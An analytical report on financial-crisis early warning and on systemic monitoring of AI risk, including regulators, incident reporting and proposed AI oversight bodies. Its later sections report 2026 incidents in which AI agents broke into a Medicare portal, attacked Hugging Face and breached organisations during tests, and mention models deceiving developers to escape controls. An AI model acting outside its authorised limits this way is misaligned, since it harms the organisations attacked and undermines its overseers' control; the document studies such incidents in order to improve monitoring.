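The results hold up when the researchers set the thresholds using only past data, and when they end the sample before 2008. But red zones can last for years, as the one for American households did from 2002 to 2006, so the figures depend on fewer separate booms than there are signals. The chance of a crisis in the first year after a business signal was only 13 per cent. Geithner was therefore too pessimistic about whether anyone can anticipate a crisis, but Paulson was right about the timing.

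### Why these methods would have missed the four failures

Both methods predict banking crises from the debts of households and ordinary companies. In the first three episodes, the dangerous borrowers were financial firms, whose repo loans and swaps do not appear in those totals. Only the fourth episode, the bank failures of 2023, even resembles what Greenwood and colleagues were trying to predict. But SVB had far more deposits than loans, and its losses came from government-backed bonds.

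The United States or Britain may have happened to be near a red zone at the time, but supervisors who acted on that signal would have looked for borrowers who could not repay their mortgages or company loans. None of the four failures started with such borrowers. A three-year window is also of little use against a firm like Archegos, whose positions grew more than fourfold in two months.

Nobody can yet build similar statistics for sudden shortages of cash. Greenwood and colleagues had 50 crises that resembled one another, but the four failures came from different markets and each involved a different kind of investor.

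Supervisors can still rank firms by how vulnerable they are, as they could have with SVB. This is easier than predicting when a firm will fail, but it doesn't show when that will happen, and it works only if supervisors already know which weakness to rank by.

### One alarm in four

Even a good monitor of rare events is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose crises begin in 4 per cent of country-years, and a monitor warns of 80 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet years. Over 1,000 country-years, it would correctly warn of 32 crises and raise 96 false alarms, so three in four alarms would be false.

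| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| No alarm | 8 | 864 | 872 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 128 alarms are right, or one in four. In general,

share of alarms that are right = (crisis rate × share caught) ÷ (crisis rate × share caught + quiet rate × false alarm rate)

where the quiet rate is one minus the crisis rate. To be right half the time, this monitor would have to cut false alarms from 10 per cent of quiet years to about 3 per cent. Rarer crises make the problem worse. Daníelsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, a lecture by an economist at the London School of Economics, puts the rate at one crisis in 43 years, and at that rate only about one alarm in six would be right.

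The alarm is still worth having, because the chance of a crisis is 25 per cent when it sounds and less than 1 per cent when it does not, compared with 4 per cent overall.

Real indicators do worse than this hypothetical one. When Greenwood and colleagues set their business thresholds low enough to catch 80 per cent of crises, almost half of all non-crisis years also had a signal in the three years before them. About 21 per cent of the signals were right, even if a crisis at any time in the next three years counts as a success.

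Borio and Drehmann seem to have slipped on the same arithmetic. Their false signals came in 4 to 11 per cent of quiet periods. They divided this rate by the share of crises caught, got 6 to 14 per cent, and concluded that between one and three signals in every 20 were wrong. That would follow only if crises and quiet periods were equally common. Their sample had around 400 country-years, nearly all of them quiet, so there were probably between 15 and 40 false signals, compared with nine or ten crises caught. (Some of the false signals were merely early, by their account.)

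Whether to act on an alarm that is probably wrong depends on how the benefit of acting on a true alarm compares with the harm of acting on a false one. If one alarm in four is right, acting on all of them is worthwhile when the benefit is more than three times the harm. Greenwood and colleagues use the same logic to argue for mild measures on a loose signal and stronger ones on a strict signal. They conclude that never acting makes sense only if acting on false alarms is extremely harmful.

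Greenwood and colleagues add that economies grew at a fairly normal rate after false alarms. This is weak evidence that acting on a false alarm does little harm. The researchers constructed the signals years later, so few governments can have acted on them, and the growth figures do not show how much damage needlessly tightening credit would have done. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous estimates of the benefits or harms of early action.

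### The European warning of September 2022

On 22 September 2022, the day before UK chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced his tax cuts, the board of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) agreed its first general warning. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, posted its notice of the warning, *ESRB warns about vulnerabilities in the EU financial system* (2022), on 29 September, a day after the Bank of England started buying UK government bonds.

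The ESRB's *Warning on vulnerabilities in the Union financial system* (2022) lists three severe risks: companies and households might struggle with their debts, asset prices might fall sharply, and banks might suffer as the economy weakened. It adds four "elevated" risks, in housing, commercial property, cyber attacks and government debt. It warns that a fall in asset prices could cause large losses, amplify volatility and leave firms short of cash, which is a fair description of what happened to British pension funds within days.

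The ESRB's warning was too general for any supervisor to work out which funds to contact. It was addressed to financial firms, the European Central Bank, three EU agencies and every national supervisor. It did not mention LDI funds, although many were based in Ireland and so within the EU. It mentioned leverage in investment funds once, as something that fund managers should monitor and address if it is excessive.

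A long list of risks is also likely to include at least one that happens. If each of seven risks had a 15 per cent chance of happening in the next year, and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about two in three. The ESRB's risks were linked, which lowers that figure, but one of them happening is still only weak evidence of forecasting skill.

The ESRB was more specific about banks. It wanted them to keep or increase their capital buffers, and it opposed any relaxation of clearing house rules. It recommended less on funds, partly because authorities lacked tools outside banking, which it had complained about before. Its other alerts have been narrower. *European Systemic Risk Board*, by Joyez, Massengo and colleagues, gives one on property in 2019 as an example of the ESRB's work.

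Lagarde called the warning "a clear call to action" a year later, in *The European Systemic Risk Board's first general warning one year on*. The worst case had not happened, though PostTrade 360 reported her saying that "channels of contagion could still re-emerge". Europe's banks may have been safer because they heeded the warning, or the winter may have turned out better than the ESRB feared.

The tone of official warnings might help forecast crises even if their content is too broad to be useful. In *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports* (2017), Correa, Garud and colleagues scored the positive and negative words in reports from 30 countries between 2005 and 2015, and found that a more negative tone tended to precede banking crises. Those years include the 2008 crash and the euro crisis, so the finding may depend more on two large events than on independent evidence from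 30 countries.

The tone of official reports would have misled a reader about the gilt crisis. The Bank of England's 2018 study identified the investors who were later at the centre of the crisis, but calmly concluded that the risk was limited. The ESRB sounded alarmed in 2022 but did not name those investors.

### Why the target moves

Investors react to one another and to forecasts, whereas the weather does not react to a weather forecast. In a 2003 essay, Jón Daníelsson and Hyun Song Shin called the risk that these reactions create "endogenous risk". Their example was London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which put them in step with the sway and made it worse. An engineer who assumed that people walk independently would have estimated the chance of them falling into step as close to zero.

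Daníelsson describes the choice in a market shock as whether to run or stay. An example with invented figures shows why that choice is hard to predict. An investor can sell her bonds now for £95. If she waits and everyone else stays calm, they will be worth £100 again, but if the others sell, she will get £70. Selling is the better choice if she thinks the chance that the others will sell is more than one in six.

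If investors put that chance at 10 per cent, they all wait and nothing happens, but if a rumour raises it to 20 per cent, they all sell and the price falls as they feared. The bonds and debts are the same in both cases, so a supervisor with perfect records of them could not tell which would happen. A public warning can have the same effect as the rumour, which gives officials a reason to write in general terms. Daníelsson argues that nobody knows how investors or authorities will react until they are under stress. One example is the hedge funds that sold in March 2020 because of their own risk limits.

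Another difficulty is Goodhart's law. In the 1970s Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control behaviour. When SVB breached a risk limit, for instance, its managers changed an assumption about deposits, and the limit no longer measured the risk. National credit figures are harder to manipulate, because no single bank can change them much. Even so, Giese, who studied the weaknesses of the credit gap, cautions that its past success does not guarantee that it will signal future crises.

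Financial activity can also move beyond what supervisors monitor. In *Financial Stability Monitoring*, Federal Reserve economists Adrian, Covitz and Liang (2013) warned that the Dodd-Frank Act left out risks that could migrate to firms outside the federal safety net. The growth of non-banks before the dash for cash supported their warning. An indicator based on bank data can keep showing healthy conditions after the borrowing it once measured has moved to non-banks.

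A monitor looks less accurate when governments prevent the crises it warns of, because a prevented crisis leaves no record. In the table of 1,000 country-years, suppose governments act on all 128 alarms and prevent half of the 32 crises. The monitor is as good as before, but the share of alarms followed by a crisis falls from one in four to one in eight. If governments prevent all 32, every alarm looks false, and a statistician who studied the record would recommend closing the monitor. The way to check whether the alarms were false is to compare countries that had the same signal, where some acted and others did not.

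### Tracking weaknesses instead of triggers

Official monitors have a reply to all this, which is that they look for vulnerabilities and do not try to predict triggers. Adrian, Covitz and Liang (2014) base a monitoring programme on that distinction and track five vulnerabilities:

- leverage
- maturity transformation (funding long-term assets with short-term money)
- connections between firms
- complexity
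- the pricing of risk, meaning how little extra return investors accept for taking it

They look for each of these in banks, shadow banks (lenders outside the banking system), asset markets and ordinary borrowers, which makes twenty combinations to watch. The Federal Reserve (2025) still bases its monitoring on the distinction, and the IMF uses a similar matrix of indicators. *Monitoring Global Financial Stability* (Adrian, He and colleagues, 2019) says that instability remains difficult to forecast, but that economists now understand better how vulnerabilities amplify shocks.

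The evidence from credit booms supports this approach. A red zone measures vulnerability and contains no information about triggers, yet crises followed red zones several times as often as they followed normal years. The four failures partly support the approach, since each weakness was at least partly known.

A monitor with twenty weaknesses to watch still needs forecasts to decide which ones deserve action. Calling a weakness serious means judging that a shock large enough to expose it is reasonably likely. In 2018 the Bank of England described the leverage of pension funds accurately but misjudged how likely such a shock was. A shock is also hard to separate from a weakness when the weakness makes the shock larger, as in 2022, when forced sales caused nearly half of the fall in gilt prices.

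The reply is also hard to prove wrong, because a monitor that reports a vulnerability can say that no trigger came if nothing happens. A fair test would check whether the firms and markets it rated weakest suffer most when a shock arrives. British pension funds with larger repo and swap positions did sell more in 2022, so such ratings can be informative. Monitors could publish their ratings in advance, at least for markets, so that others could check them afterwards. Publishing ratings of named banks might start a run.

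Adrian and colleagues point out that policies that make crises less likely may do so only by making borrowing and lending more expensive in quiet times.

### Better models or bigger buffers

Some economists conclude that monitors need better tools. Liang (2013), in *Systemic Risk Monitoring and Financial Stability*, asks for better data, better models of how shocks spread and better communication between authorities. The Archegos case supports her call for better data, and the 2018 pension test supports her call for better models.

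More data does not solve every problem, because most of it comes from ordinary days. Daníelsson argues that AI systems will therefore learn little about crises and will have the least relevant data when the authorities need them most. He still wants supervisors to build AI systems that can query firms' own systems about how they would respond to a shock. This would address firms' hidden reactions directly, much as the Bank of England's system-wide exercise did by asking people. But the answers would still be predictions about behaviour that nobody had yet seen under stress.

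Others would rely less on prediction. Andrew Haldane, then a senior Bank of England official, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros argued in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*, that bank rules should be simple, like the method a dog uses to catch a frisbee. The dog runs so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant, and it usually catches the frisbee without calculating its path. Among about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, a plain ratio of capital to total assets distinguished the later failures better than the official ratio, which weights each asset by its estimated risk.

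John Kay and Mervyn King, a former Governor of the Bank of England, go further in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that for many important questions there is no sound basis for any probability, so people should look for plans that hold up in very different futures. Their argument fits sudden shortages of cash well but credit booms less well, because fifty past crises give some basis for saying that the risk of a crisis has risen from 7 per cent to 45 per cent.

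Simple rules also have weaknesses. A plain capital ratio would not have reflected most of SVB's bond losses. The leverage ratio, one such rule, may have discouraged dealers from buying Treasuries in March 2020. Investors may also rush to withdraw money from a fund before its buffer falls to a published minimum, as they did with money market funds.

Whether to keep buffers in place permanently or raise them only after an alarm depends partly on cost. The earlier example of the imaginary monitor can illustrate this if we assume that a buffer halves the damage from a crisis.

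| Policy over 1,000 country-years | Years with the buffer | Crises with the buffer in place |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Only after an alarm | 128 | 32 |
| Always | 1,000 | 40 |

On these figures, raising the buffer after an alarm is better than doing nothing if a crisis costs more than eight times as much as a year of the buffer. Keeping the buffer permanently costs another 872 years of the buffer and softens eight more crises, so it is better than waiting for an alarm only if a crisis costs more than 218 times as much as a year of the buffer. Supervisors should therefore keep a buffer permanently if it is cheap relative to a crisis, and raise a more expensive one only after an alarm.

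The Federal Reserve (2021) already uses its assessment of vulnerabilities to design stress tests and to help set the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that large banks must hold when the risk of unusual losses is high. A credit boom often allows two or three years, which is enough time for a bank to build up capital.

The calculation assumes firms have time to build the buffer after the alarm. LDI funds had only a few days in September 2022, so only a buffer they already held could have helped.

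## Who monitors AI risk across companies, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

Several public bodies test individual AI models, but almost nobody has the job of a systemic AI monitor, which is to work out how the risks add up across developers (who train models), deployers (who build them into products and services) and users. A systemic monitor might ask how many banks and hospitals would be in trouble on the same day if one widely used model failed. It might also ask whether agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as searching websites and running programs) from different companies make each other's mistakes worse. Testing one model at a time can't show either, just as the Bank of England's 2018 test of individual pension funds could not show what their combined sales would do to gilts.

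### What public bodies can see and order

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. It enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

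A scientific panel of independent experts supports the Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send a formal alert, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate.

"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in finance. It refers to harm that one of the most capable models could spread through the many products built on it, such as a fault that disrupts thousands of businesses. The definition is a poor fit for harm that arises when several ordinary models react to one another, because no single model is the source. The Office could still look for patterns across different developers' reports, but each report and alert starts from one model.

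A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for reporting incidents to the Office. A developer has two days to report if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten or fifteen days for other kinds of serious harm. Each period begins when the developer learns of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident.

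Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government's technology department, tests the models that developers agree to share, publishes findings and advises ministers. It cannot order a company to do anything. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Because both bodies test models from several companies, they can compare capabilities across the industry. They learn much less about how customers use the models or which services depend on them.

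Testing can cause incidents as well as reveal dangers. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that models took unauthorised action against outside systems during evaluations at the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make AI developers report incidents or submit to audits. California's law took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. It also creates an AI office inside the state's financial regulator.

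California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, and injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model or loss of control over one. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that broke into a website and injured nobody would probably not qualify. California does ask large developers for regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, since other monitors might never see those models.

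### Promises by the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), describes it fairly. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but would need information from other companies to see whether they all have the same weakness.

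Anthropic also promised in September to place outside evaluators inside the company, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a laboratory could see unreleased models and records of what agents had done, so they would have a better chance of noticing problems early than people outside it.

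But each company would choose what to show evaluators and could end the arrangement unless a contract or law prevented it. An evaluator working inside several companies could also look for weaknesses they share, if confidentiality agreements allowed it to use what it learned at one company when examining another.

| Monitor | What it can see | What it can order | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
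| EU AI Office | Documents, incident reports and models | Fixes, restrictions, withdrawal and fines | Mostly single models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share | Nothing | Single models, which it can compare |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that developers share | Nothing | Single models, which it can compare |
| State authorities in California and New York | Incident reports from developers | Fines, through the courts | Single developers |
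| Evaluators inside laboratories | What the company shows them | Nothing | One company at a time |
| Financial authorities | Use of AI by the firms they supervise | Changes at those firms, but not usually at AI developers | Single firms, and dependence they share |

### How financial authorities monitor AI

Financial authorities monitor AI risk through the firms that buy AI services. They already supervise thousands of these firms, so they can ask what the firms have in common. This makes their work the closest thing to systemic AI monitoring, although it covers only one industry.

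In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members about this work and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes their monitoring as "still at an early stage". Most collected data on how widely firms used AI. Far fewer could measure the four weaknesses that the FSB had identified a year earlier:

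- dependence on a small number of AI suppliers
- markets moving together because firms use similar models or data
- cyber attacks
- unreliable models, poor data and weak governance

One difficulty is that firms describe the same kind of AI system differently. A bank that buys a model and then modifies it may report it as a third-party model or as its own. In a hypothetical example, ten banks detect fraud with systems that run on the same model. Four banks buy it from the developer, three buy it through a software company and three have modified it themselves. A survey might record four customers of the developer, three customers of the software company and three in-house systems. If the developer withdrew the model, all ten banks would have a problem, but the survey would suggest that only four did.

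Supervisors also need to know how critical each use of AI is. A model that summarises meetings can fail for a week without much harm, but one that approves payments may cause serious harm if it fails for an hour. The FSB says surveys alone may be too crude to show this, because a supervisor has to understand how the model fits into a firm's operations and whether the firm could replace it. In 2025 financial firms seemed to make little use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for critical functions. That was reassuring, but adoption was still at an early stage and such use may have grown since.

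Fewer than half of the FSB members surveyed collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, but its survey does not measure how important that use is and covers the largest financial firms unevenly. Voluntary surveys may also leave out firms that prefer not to discuss what they do. Authorities can require answers from a bank, but the developers and cloud companies that supply its AI are often outside the regulatory perimeter.

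The most serious gap is in data on markets moving together. The failures of 2020 to 2023 all worsened because many people did the same thing at once. Yet only a few authorities collected information on this risk, mostly by asking firms to rank it against other risks or by talking to people in the market. A firm's opinion of this risk is poor evidence because the firm sees its own model's decisions but not its competitors'.

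Some authorities also want rules that treat all technologies alike, so they prefer to rely on existing reports of cyber attacks and outages. This saves firms from filling in another form, but the reports may not show when a shared AI model caused a failure. The FSB suggests shorter surveys, more information sharing between regulators and common definitions. One authority said its voluntary survey had a very high response rate because the questions were simple.

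### Why similar models could make a crisis worse

Advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board examined how AI could amplify existing weaknesses in finance. In a summary of their December 2025 report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues warn that firms using a few similar models may all respond to a shock in the same way. If the models produce a signal to sell after a piece of news, the firms could all sell the same asset within seconds. The fall in price would then force leveraged firms to sell more.

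They also argue that AI models may underestimate losses that have seldom happened, because the models learn mostly from the past. If many firms rely on similar estimates, they are likely to make the same mistake. New information could then lead them all to revise their estimates and try to sell at once, even before any such loss has happened.

The advisers want supervisors to build their own AI systems where possible. A supervisor that relies on commercial tools may trust what the industry reports about itself, which the advisers say happened with complex derivatives before 2008. They also propose raising capital and liquidity buffers where AI makes runs faster, using circuit breakers (automatic pauses in trading) more widely, and giving AI suppliers a financial stake in how their products perform.

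These mechanisms are plausible, but Cecchetti and colleagues do not measure how much AI has already changed markets. They write that adjusting existing tools is probably enough to keep the system resilient, yet also that dependence on a few AI suppliers may require fundamental changes beyond the current rules for banks. The second statement is easier to defend, because extra capital can absorb a bank's losses from an outage but cannot get its payment system working again.

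Both the full ESRB (2025) report and the summary call for authorities to keep up with the technology. The report's conclusion warns that falling behind could mean more financial instability and more frequent official intervention.

### The warning to the G20 in August 2026

Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and Governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August 2026. The FSB (2026) says in its summary of the letter that the most advanced AI models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber attacks enough to undermine confidence across markets. In a press release, the FSB (2026) calls this the most immediate concern about such models.

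Bailey reasoned that because financial firms in different countries use the same technology suppliers, an attack could spread through them even if each bank had protected its own systems reasonably well. He told firms to prepare for several of them to lose service at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from empty machines. Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability* quotes him as saying "many jurisdictions do not have the protocols in place" to manage the development and release of advanced models. The European Central Bank had asked eurozone banks for plans to deal with the threat by 31 October.

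Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) says that the letter also covered Bailey's concern about AI companies and large cloud providers investing in one another, which could spread a shock from one to the others. More investors had also borrowed to buy shares while AI-related valuations were high. A disappointing year for AI could therefore hurt markets even if every model worked as intended.

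This warning is more useful than the ESRB's general warning of 2022 because it ranks the risks, while the earlier one listed several severe risks without putting one first. But it is weak evidence of foresight about AI agents, because in July companies had already disclosed intrusions by their agents. The FSB showed more foresight in 2024, when it mentioned that AI systems acting outside legal or ethical limits could harm financial stability. But that mention, in a broad survey, gave supervisors little to act on.

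Bailey sent another letter on 12 October, which the FSB (2026) said set out its work on AI and stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Three days later, the FSB published twelve recommended practices for financial firms that adopt AI. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB dropped July guidance that had told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warned that agents do not reason like people, that they may pursue a goal in unexpected ways, and that their abilities can change when they gain new tools. A supervisor's record of which models a bank uses could therefore become out of date even if the bank keeps the same model.

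### When people noticed the incidents of 2026

The disclosed intrusions by AI agents give a first indication of how quickly people notice when agents act outside their limits. An agent that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

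The Hugging Face dates come from Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's disclosure, which Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed or reported it first | When others learned of it |
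|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI | Government agency emailed on 10 September; public told on 24 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | Public told of the attack on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic | Public told on 30 July |

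The Medicare intrusion is the best documented of the incidents. It happened on 18 June in the United States, which was already 19 June in Australia. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) says OpenAI discovered it on 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* later reported, based on emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November, that OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August Australian time. The following breakdown of the delay uses Australian dates.

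| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion until OpenAI had recorded it | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 29 |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials knew | 9 |
| From then until the government told the public | 5 |

More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion. No reporting deadline would have shortened that part, because deadlines run from discovery. A 72-hour deadline, if it had covered this incident, would have moved the email 26 days earlier, to mid-August. The agency would still have learned of the intrusion 57 days after it happened.

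OpenAI found the intrusion only because it was searching old records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* says the company began a broad review of its models' behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face, and according to the later timeline, the review covered billions of runs. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack in July, OpenAI might have found the June intrusion much later or not at all.

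The Australian government did not notice the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why its systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but the agency could not start fixing the weakness until it knew about it, and somebody else might have found the weakness in the meantime.

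The email was further delayed because OpenAI sent it to a public inbox for security tips, and Services Australia's staff did not see it until almost 36 hours later. On 14 September they began checking whether the weakness was real, and the next day they told the country's cyber intelligence agency. OpenAI chose a poor way to contact a government about its own agent, but Services Australia also had no faster process for such a message.

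The harm was small. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. He also said in September that the agent's contact with other government websites appeared entirely normal. But according to the November timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The government has since carried out a rapid review and is considering a law on AI safety for 2027.

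### What so few incidents can show

The Medicare incident is a single case, but it proves that an agent can break into a government website without its developer or the website's owner noticing for weeks. It also shows that a developer can find an intrusion long afterwards if it has kept records of what its agents did. Together with the Hugging Face incident, it shows that either the developer or the organisation attacked may notice first, so a monitor would need reports from both.

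These cases cannot show how often such intrusions happen or how long they usually take to detect, because they include only intrusions that somebody noticed and disclosed. Suppose ten intrusions happened in June and July, and by the end of September companies had noticed three of them, after 3, 20 and 54 days. The average delay for those three would be about 26 days. The other seven would have gone unnoticed for at least two months, so the typical delay across all ten would be more than twice that average.

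The timing of disclosures is also a poor guide to whether the problem is growing. Companies searched harder after July, so some of what they reported in August and September had happened earlier. OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaving agents in the week before the Medicare announcement, and Reuters reported on 9 September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. A company that keeps good records and searches them may appear more dangerous than one that never looks. Incident counts would be easier to interpret if each company also published how many agent runs it had searched and how.

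None of the three cases tested whether a monitor could detect a risk that no single company creates. The attack on Hugging Face came closest, but it involved only one developer's agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that around 700 of about 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. This was a large-scale failure of coordination and oversight, but OpenAI had the records needed to investigate it. If agents from several developers had caused the damage together, each company would have held only part of the record.

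## Whether an AI monitor could do better than the financial ones

Several people have proposed new AI bodies to cover what today's monitors miss, and many modeled theirs on a financial institution. They chose different institutions, so they expect a monitor to catch different things.

### Proposals modelled on finance

Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI Power Paradox*, called for a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Ian Bremmer runs a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman then ran the AI company Inflection. The proposed board would assess weaknesses, work directly with the largest technology companies and coordinate governments when an AI crisis threatened to spread. It could also take down an extremely dangerous model posted online, or direct national authorities to do so.

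Bremmer and Suleyman want their board to have this power, which the FSB lacks. They think a single "breakout" model could cause untold damage, so one unregulated country would be enough to defeat the scheme. If they are right, the FSB is the wrong body to copy.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of monitor in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that is supervised by the SEC and funded by the American stockbrokers it polices. The new body would test leading AI models for up to 30 days before release, looking for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but later leading models would have to pass before entering the US market.

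This body would mostly catch dangers in one model at a time, before release. Hassabis gives one sentence to what happens after release, when companies would work with the body on critical vulnerabilities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day. That would settle who can act, but the agency would still examine one model at a time.

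FINRA's record is a reason for caution. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that it gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" but gave the label to none in the first year. A consulting firm that advises on lawsuits against brokers counted at least 13 that deserved it. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council has used its power over non-banks to designate four firms, but none since 2014. The White House drafted an order to create an AI body of this kind, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

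Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, pay more attention to what happens after release. They would have the new body certify each company's continuous monitoring of its models, because a model can change between tests. They would also tie the companies' funding of the body to guaranteed access, including to models used only internally, so that no company could quietly withdraw its funding or its access.

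Two proposals cover only finance. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a stress test in which many firms' AI models fail together, and extra capital requirements for firms whose models are too alike. Daníelsson suggests that supervisors keep a continuously updated display of which models firms use and for what, when those models change, and whether firms are adjusting their risks at the same time.

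### Mehta's early warning system

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for catching risks across companies. The plan starts with models that AI companies use for their own research and testing, which are often more capable than anything on sale and which few laws cover. It adds released products in a second phase.

Company staff, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a standing group of specialists, who would already have agreed what to do first, such as cutting a model off from the network. The coordinator would also look for patterns that no company can see alone, and would send an alert if, for example, the same trick for getting round safeguards worked at two companies within one reporting period.

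Mehta also wants riskier models to carry stronger safeguards, much as riskier banks hold more capital. The main measure is

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^26 calculations, scores it 0.5 for autonomy and keeps it in a sandbox (a sealed test environment), so that its reach is 0.01. Multiplying the three numbers gives 2 × 10^24. If the developer then connects the model to its customers' systems and reach rises to 0.5, the result is 10^26, fifty times higher. A test of the model alone would miss this increase, because the model itself hasn't changed.

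However, the measure could miss a build-up across the whole industry, because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models so far. If every leading model became twice as autonomous in a year, their autonomy scores would stay the same, and the industry total would not reflect the increase. Mehta would also track benchmark results and dangerous-capability tests, which should pick up some of this, but a monitor meant to notice a general build-up should still score models on a fixed scale.

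### The four questions, put to AI

Many of the weaknesses are already documented. In 2024 the FSB listed dependence on a few suppliers and similar models behaving alike, and Mehta lists what AI companies share, from cloud providers to testing tools. These descriptions are about as general as the pre-2020 warnings about hedge fund leverage, and far less specific than the Bank of England's 2018 study of pension funds.

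The data exist but are scattered. Developers keep records of how customers use the models they host on their own or rented computers. Companies that build products on those models know more about what each customer is trying to do. Both usually keep their records private, for good confidentiality and commercial reasons. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy, and the developer receives no record of its use.

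Most tests cover a single model, and it is hard to know how severe a test of several models together should be. The Bank of England had more than twenty years of daily gilt yields and still chose a shock that was too small. Nobody has a comparable history of AI failures. Testers might simulate the loss of one popular model for an hour, or of three for a week, and past data would hardly help them choose between the two scenarios.

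The power to act is greatest for hosted models, because their developers can change or withdraw them and the EU's AI Office can order developers to do so. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that nobody can recall published weights. The power that Bremmer and Suleyman want for their board would let it remove a model from a website, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

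### What makes AI harder to monitor

Supervisors can add up financial exposures because they are all measured in money. If two banks each have $2 billion at risk with the same client, their combined exposure is $4 billion. AI use has no such common unit, and ten million requests to summarise emails may matter less than ten requests to change the settings of a water plant.

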